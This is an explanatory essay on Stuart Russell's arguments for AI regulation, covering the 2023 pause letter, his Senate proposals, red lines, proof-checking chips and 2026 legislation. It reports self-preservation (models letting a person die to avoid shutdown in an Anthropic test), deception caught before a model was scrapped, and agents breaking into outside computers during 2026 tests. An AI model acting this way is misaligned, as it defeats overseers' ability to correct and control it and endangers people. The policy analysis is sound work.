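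A more basic objection is that the danger is unproven. Samuel (2023), in *Response to the March 2023 'Pause Giant AI Experiments'*, accepted that people could misuse AI but complained that the letter cited "ambiguous risks". Russell had answered several versions of this objection in 2019. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, Russell took on some well-known sceptics:

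- Ng had compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell replied that people were already spending huge sums on the journey without asking what they would breathe when they arrived.
- Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, said machines would have no instinct for self-preservation unless someone built it in. Russell replied, as in his coffee example, that almost any objective would have the same effect.
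- The roboticist Rodney Brooks doubted that a program clever enough to subvert society could fail to understand the trouble it was causing. Russell replied that understanding the trouble would not stop it.
- The psychologist Steven Pinker trusted the safety culture of advanced societies. Russell replied that a safety culture consists of people pointing out what could go wrong.

How far these replies apply to LLMs depends partly on the less certain argument about imitation.

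Hanson thought it was too early to plan for superintelligence. He compared it to planning for nuclear weapons in the year 1500 after hearing of them as an abstract possibility, and recommended gathering resources and waiting until people knew more about the systems. Russell's usual answer is that if astronomers found an asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work. Hanson thought this comparison overstated what people knew, since nobody could yet describe the "asteroid". His position was reasonable in 2020, but it depended on superintelligence being decades away.

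### What happened to the pause

The six months ended in September 2023 without a pause. When the World Economic Forum's interviewer said there had been none so far, Russell called that "up for debate" and gave three hopeful signs. China had proposed rules so strict that some people read them as a ban on LLMs, the US Senate's majority leader was planning tough legislation, and OpenAI had said it would not be training GPT-5. But China softened its rules before they took effect in August 2023, Congress passed no such law, and OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025. Elon Musk, one of the pause letter's best-known signatories, launched a rival AI company, xAI, within months of signing.

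### How Russell's doubts about LLMs have aged

Russell gave the senators an unusually specific list of what LLMs could not do. Most of it is out of date.

| Limit Russell described in July 2023 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| No memory beyond the text in the context window | Assistants store information and retrieve it in later conversations |
| No long deliberation before answering | Models reason at length in writing before they answer |
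| Difficulty devising complex plans | Teams of AI agents work for days on one problem |
| Errors in multi-digit addition | Models use software for arithmetic and produce computer-checked proofs |
| No consistent internal model of the world | Much better answers, but still some inconsistency |

The change is clearest in mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. Russell had said in 2023 that nobody had even the beginning of an idea how LLMs could match an achievement like LIGO, the observatory that detected gravitational waves. The proof is a much larger discovery than he seemed to expect from LLMs, although LIGO also took instruments and decades of physics.

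His doubts about consistency have held up better. In *Humanity's First Exam*, a November 2026 test of questions that people find easy, Google researchers found that the five best models answered at least 96% correctly on a single try. When the models had to be right every time, across repeated attempts and slightly altered questions, their average score fell to 86%.

Russell's forecast has not failed outright, because he said only that scaling would not be enough *by itself*, and developers also added other things, including reinforcement learning, written reasoning and software tools. He did underestimate how far developers could get by adding to LLMs, though he had warned senators not to count on the missing pieces remaining undiscovered.

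### The superintelligence statement

In October 2025 Russell signed another statement from the Future of Life Institute. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support.

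Russell described the 2025 statement as a requirement for adequate safety measures, not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense. That description is generous, because the pause letter asked for at least six months, while the 2025 statement sets no end date and scientists might take decades to reach the consensus it requires. The statement also comes closer to the kind of ban he doubted in 2019, because a regulator would have to decide which research counts as developing superintelligence. It is consistent with his long-held view that nobody should build AGI before solving the problem of control.

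### Warnings in court and in public

Russell made his most precise statement about acceptable risk in pre-trial testimony in December 2025, for Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of betraying its founding promise to remain a non-profit. In the testimony, quoted in PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, he said people would accept an extinction risk of about 1 in 100 million per year, comparable to the background risk from asteroids. He contrasted this with a 25% estimate he attributed to the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, and said several AI company chiefs gave figures in the same range.

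Over a century, Russell's limit adds up to about one in a million, so a 25% risk would be 250,000 times too high. He acknowledged that he did not know where such estimates came from, but even if they were wildly exaggerated, the risk would still be far above his limit. The weaker part of the testimony was his claim that AI systems "consider their own existence to be more important than that of human beings". PC Gamer suggests he had in mind experiments such as one by Anthropic, in which models let a person die to avoid being shut down. The researchers invented that emergency to see what the models would do, so the result shows a possible behaviour rather than a settled preference.

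He testified at the trial in May 2026 as Musk's only expert witness on AI technology, charging $5,000 an hour. According to SecurityWeek's *Worries About AI’s Risks to Humanity Loom Over the Trial*, he said the "winner take all" race for AGI was itself a threat to humanity. The judge had already told the lawyers that AI safety was not on trial. eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s ‘Tension’ Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case* (2026) concluded that his testimony helped jurors understand the race but did not answer the central legal question.

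Russell had described the same race at a summit in New Delhi in February. Bove (2026) reported in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* that Russell said the heads of the main AI companies each wanted to disarm but could not do it alone, because competitors would overtake them and investors would remove them. He blamed governments for a "total dereliction of duty" in letting private companies gamble with everyone's lives.

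By November he was also warning about open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026) reports that he thinks such models could, within a year, pose a threat comparable to arming billions of people. Users could remove the safeguards and get help making biological weapons, and nobody can recall a model once it has spread. He proposed building a safety lock into chips, much as he had in 2023.

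### The industry's own calls to slow down

In July 2026 more than 1,100 AI company employees signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September their employers joined the call. Euronews reported growing calls from AI developers for a slowdown and growing fear of losing control (*KI-Entwickler fordern Bremskurs, Sorge vor Kontrollverlust wächst*, 2026). CBS News described company leaders asking for a global slowdown and government oversight (*Risk of AI "going rogue" is very real*, 2026). It also interviewed a Carnegie Mellon professor who thought the risk of AI going rogue was real but the dire warnings were misplaced.

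These calls support what Russell said in New Delhi about company chiefs wanting to slow down together. They are weaker evidence that any of the chiefs would accept a binding limit, since an executive who calls for a worldwide slowdown can keep training models until it happens.

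## Red lines and the burden of proof

Russell wants binding law in place of voluntary restraint. *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, given to a Senate subcommittee on 25 July 2023, contains a long list of proposals. They rest on the principle, already applied to aviation, medicines and nuclear power, that a provider must show that a product meets set safety criteria before selling it. If a provider can't do that, Russell accepts that the product won't be sold ("so be it").

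### The proposals to the Senate

Russell asked for:

- **Licences and registration.** AI providers would need a licence, and a register would cover hardware, software and possibly large training runs. Russell pointed out that a US restaurant needs about ten permits to open, and some 50,000 new ones open every year anyway.
- **A new federal agency** that could write its own rules. The European Union had to add a whole section on LLMs to its AI Act, because its drafters had not thought of them at the start.
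- **A right to know** whether one is dealing with a person or a machine.
- **Access for researchers** to systems and data that could be used to manipulate large numbers of people.
- **Withdrawal from the market**, possibly with fines, of any system that behaves unacceptably. His examples included copying itself, breaking into other computers and defaming real people.
- **A termination obligation.** Providers would need a proven way to shut down a system and all its copies, and would have to use it if, say, the system began copying itself.
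- **International coordination**, through a body perhaps modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

He also noted that many AI researchers want a ban on algorithms that can decide to kill people.

Four days earlier, major AI companies had announced voluntary commitments that listed several kinds of unacceptable behaviour. But the companies promised only to "give significant attention" to them.

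Russell called his basic safety requirements necessary but not sufficient. A system that never copies itself or defames anyone can still do great harm. A rule against existential risk would go further, but nobody knew how to write one that applied only to dangerous systems. Regulators also could not prescribe a safe template, as they can with standard reactor designs, because no general-purpose AI design came with comparable guarantees. Continuing the nuclear comparison, Russell said that existing methods such as training on human feedback "leak radioactivity continuously and explode frequently".

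### From "safe" to red lines

In July Russell's basic requirements focused on withdrawing systems that misbehaved, but by December he wanted proof before release that they would not misbehave. Russell (2023), in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, told a Senate forum that "safe" was too general and poorly defined to enforce as a requirement. He said developers should instead prove that their systems would not do certain obviously unacceptable things, which he called red lines.

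He later told the German newspaper Handelsblatt (2026) that safety is fairly easy to define for an aircraft, which should not touch the ground unless the pilot wants it to. But people can use a general AI system in countless ways, he said, so nobody can list all the ways it might cause harm.

The burden of proof matters most when nobody understands the product. If a regulator must show that a model is dangerous, a model nobody understands will probably be released, since the regulator can't see inside it any better than the developer can. Russell's rule would keep that model off the market.

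### What makes a good red line

Russell gave two tests for red lines in his July 2024 talk to safety researchers. A red line should be clear, ideally so clear that software can detect violations. It should also be politically defensible, because he expected the companies to spend heavily on lobbying against it.

He and eight colleagues developed these tests in the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*. They wanted the behaviour to be well defined and measurable, the harm to be severe and obviously unacceptable, and the rule to apply in every country and context. They also wanted compliance to require real engineering, well beyond filtering the system's output. They listed nine candidate red lines without endorsing any, and admitted some fell short. For example, whether advice on building weapons is effective depends on what the user already knows.

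Unauthorised self-copying is a good red line by these tests. Running a copy of a model takes a large file of numbers and a computer to process it, and a data centre can log both. The harm is easy to explain, because switching off one machine does little to stop a system that is also running elsewhere. No government has an obvious reason to want such copying.

Even so, the rule depends on what counts as permission. Cloud services start extra copies of a model when demand rises, and an agent may launch others to share its work. A regulator could handle these cases by requiring developers to declare in advance how many copies may run and where.

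Deception makes a much worse red line. An inspector could not tell a lie from an honest mistake without knowing what the model had worked out internally. People may also want a model to deceive in some cases, such as bluffing at poker or helping to keep a surprise party secret. The World Economic Forum list therefore includes only a narrower rule, that a machine must not pass itself off as human.

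Testers can catch some deception, as OpenAI did before it scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra. But the most worrying kind fools the testers, and a developer can't rule that out by pointing to tests the model passed.

### Making AI safe and making safe AI

In the same talk, Russell called the phrase "making AI safe" a conceptual trap. The phrase implies that AI systems simply arrive and safety researchers must then fix them, as if an alien spaceship had landed and someone had to make its contents harmless. He wanted developers to make safe AI instead, meaning systems whose construction guarantees their behaviour.

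Besides assistance games, he suggested two ways to do this. One was to build systems from parts that engineers understand, combined in ways they also understand, so that engineers can analyse the whole as they would a power plant. The other was the "formal oracle", an AI that only chooses which mathematically valid step to take next in a proof or calculation. It could be very useful, and it could not lie about what follows from its inputs.

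Russell's group had found an example of the limits of testing. According to his Senate testimony, some Go programs were rated more than 1,000 points above the best human player, yet an average player could beat them with an unusual but legal style of play that would not trouble a human opponent. The weakness had gone unnoticed through years of excellent results.

It is also hard to show by testing that a model will almost never cross a red line. If a model has probability *p* of crossing the line in any one conversation, the chance that it never does so in *n* independent test conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that *p* is below one in a billion, testers would need about three billion conversations without a crossing. Even then, the result would apply only to the kinds of conversation they had tested.

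*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which Russell co-wrote, argues that tests alone are not enough for the most safety-critical systems, and that above some threshold of risk or capability, developers should have to provide evidence that justifies high confidence that a system is safe.

### Chips that check for proof

A legal duty would not stop someone who ignored the law. Russell told the senators that policing the spread of software was essentially impossible. He therefore developed the idea he had raised on the radio in April, that computers should run only programs they could confirm were safe.

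At first the check could be simple. The chip would look for a cryptographic signature from an authorised producer, much as web browsers already do, though somebody would have to decide who was authorised. Russell preferred proof-carrying code, a technique from the 1990s that needs no such authority. It has three steps:

1. The chip's designers fix a safety rule in precise mathematical terms.
2. The programmer writes a program and attaches a proof that it obeys the rule.
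3. The chip checks the proof against the program and refuses to run it if the proof fails.

Finding a proof can be very hard, but checking one is quick and mechanical. If someone changes the program, the old proof will normally no longer apply to it.

Russell admitted that the change would be a "huge lift" for governments, industry and users. He hoped to speed it up by having software companies release new versions that ran only on the checking machines, so that people would want to buy the machines.

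The bigger difficulty is that nobody knows how to prove that a language model will never help a terrorist, although programmers can already prove that some programs never access memory they should not. The chips could enforce signatures much sooner than they could enforce proofs of good behaviour.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Russell has also promoted red lines through the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together scientists from China and the West. He convened the first with Bengio and two Chinese computer scientists, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang. It took place in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford.

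CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) reports that participants proposed immediately terminating any system that crossed a red line, along with all its copies. Before deploying a system, developers would have to satisfy regulators that it would not cross these lines. For the most advanced models, they would also have to do so during training. Russell said that developers who could not demonstrate safety "cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop." The scientists also asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

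In Beijing in March 2024 the scientists named the lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* and Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* give five, and Russell was among the signatories. No AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance
- unduly increase its own power and influence
- substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction
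- carry out cyberattacks that cause serious harm on its own
- deceive its creators about how likely it is to cross another line

The first of these covers creating new systems of similar or greater ability as well as simple copying, which makes it less clear-cut. If engineers use a model to write most of the code for its successor, a regulator would have to decide how much human involvement is enough.

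*Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* reports that the Beijing group presented the lines to senior Chinese officials, who were enthusiastic. Russell says companies repeatedly argue that strict rules would let China dominate the world. The officials' enthusiasm is modest evidence against that argument, though it did not commit the Chinese government to anything.

The scientists focused on emergencies when they met in Venice that September. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) describes their plan for agreements under which national AI safety authorities would meet and commit to measures such as registering models. Scientists at the 2025 meeting in Shanghai again called for red lines, and also called for research on AI that is safe by design, according to AI Safety China's *Special Edition*.

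Russell also attended the fifth dialogue, at the Royal Society in London in April 2026. According to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), the participants warned that groups with limited technical skill could gain some of the cyberattack capabilities of states within a year. They urged countries to work together against AI-driven cyberattacks and biological misuse.

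### The Global Call and its deadline

In September 2025 more than 200 public figures issued the Global Call for AI Red Lines, timed for the UN General Assembly. They asked governments to agree on international red lines, with working enforcement, by the end of 2026. At the press briefing, Niki Iliadis of The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, said that the world would eventually need an independent institution "with teeth", according to The Verge Today.

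Governments will almost certainly miss the deadline. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that on 23 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, was still asking them to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year. A framework completed on that schedule would be almost a year late and need not contain any red lines.

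The idea has gained official support. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for common safety limits and independent verification, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026). Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) reported that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission wanted mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and possibly an international oversight body.

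The United States is the main obstacle. President Trump told the General Assembly in September that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, as quoted in Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based in the United States, so an agreement without it would leave out many of the systems that worry Russell most.

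### Would the rule ban language models?

Nobody can prove that an LLM will never cross a red line, so critics can fairly say that Russell's rule would amount to a ban. He replies that the companies created this problem by choosing a technology that nobody can make high-confidence statements about.

In the 2024 talk Russell imagined an aviation industry that had bred ever larger birds instead of building aeroplanes. When the breeders asked for permission to carry passengers, the regulator pointed out that the birds kept eating people or dropping them in the ocean. The breeders then lobbied Congress, got rid of the safety rules and went ahead. At the Global Call briefing he made the point more directly, saying that companies "can comply by not building AGI until they know how to make it safe".

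This is a good answer for AGI, which nobody is entitled to build, but it is less convincing for products that people already use. Russell told the Senate that every AI system should meet his basic requirements before deployment, including a requirement not to defame real people. No chatbot developer could prove that its system meets this requirement, so applying the rule literally would remove every chatbot from the market. Russell has not emphasized this consequence, perhaps because it would make the rule harder to defend politically.

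A regulator could keep the burden on developers and accept less than a mathematical proof. Medicines regulators do this when they approve drugs based on clinical trials. Russell and his World Economic Forum co-authors called formal proof the "gold standard" but also suggested a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that a system is safe for a particular use.

For some red lines, a developer could also prove that the system's surroundings prevent it from crossing them. A model with no access to its own files or the internet cannot copy itself, however it behaves. This would make the rule easier to meet, except for agents whose work requires internet access.

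### Openly released models

Open-weight models are harder to control because each user has a complete copy. In December 2023 Russell proposed that every copy register itself and contain code that a regulator could use to shut it down. But he noted in the same statement that users could easily remove the safeguards from such models. A user who can do that can probably remove the shutdown code too.

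In November 2026 Russell described a stronger version, a universal shutdown mechanism for AI agents. Daily Baltic reported him saying that it would be difficult to build but necessary. It would need a cryptographic code that a dangerous model could not decipher, disable or erase by copying itself. Software alone can't stop a determined user from editing software, so the mechanism would also need the lock built into chips that he has proposed.

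Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce the risks of such models, but only if applied at the right chokepoints. Chip manufacturing is one, but new chips would not affect the machines already in use. For now, the most practical time to apply a red line to an open model is before its release.

### What the lines leave out

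A system could stay within every clearly worded red line and still leave people with little power. This could happen if companies and governments hand it more and more decisions because it makes better ones than people do, even if it never copies itself or breaks into anything. The Ditchley participants warned that even AI systems aligned with human aims could disempower existing institutions.

The Beijing line against unduly gaining power comes closer to covering the central danger, which the lines that are easiest to enforce tend to miss. But "unduly" is the sort of word Russell wanted to avoid, and it makes the line hard to enforce, since a popular chatbot or a sales agent that wins customers also gains influence.

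Russell also set a standard that his proposal doesn't meet. He told Handelsblatt that rules are effective only if following them necessarily reduces the risk to an acceptable level, which for human extinction would presumably be zero. The requirements he proposes are necessary but not sufficient, so meeting them wouldn't guarantee that level of risk.

His best defence is that red lines would change what developers build. To prove that a capable agent will never break into another computer, a company would have to understand and control that agent far better than anyone can now. The same knowledge would help with dangers the law doesn't mention. This argument is plausible when the proof concerns the agent itself, but much less so when a company complies by locking a poorly understood model in a secure room.

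### The incidents and bills of 2026

In 2026, models from several leading AI companies entered outside computer systems during tests, and the Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* (2026) linked the behaviour of such agents to Russell's warnings. Breaking into other computers had been on his list of red lines since July 2023, so he had identified at least one that developers would soon have trouble enforcing. His rule would have required developers to prove in advance that their models could not do this, and they could not have proved it.

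Congress has moved towards some of his proposals. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), its members had put forward three major proposals on the most advanced AI by 4 December 2026, though none had become law. Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is closest to Russell's position because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, though how close depends on the evidence the regulator demands. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to others. It would also allow limits on how fast capabilities grow,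 which Russell's 2023 list did not include. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

A bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would have put the burden of proof on the government instead. The Next Web reported in October, in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, that the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. That would be very hard to show before the harm occurred if nobody understood the model.
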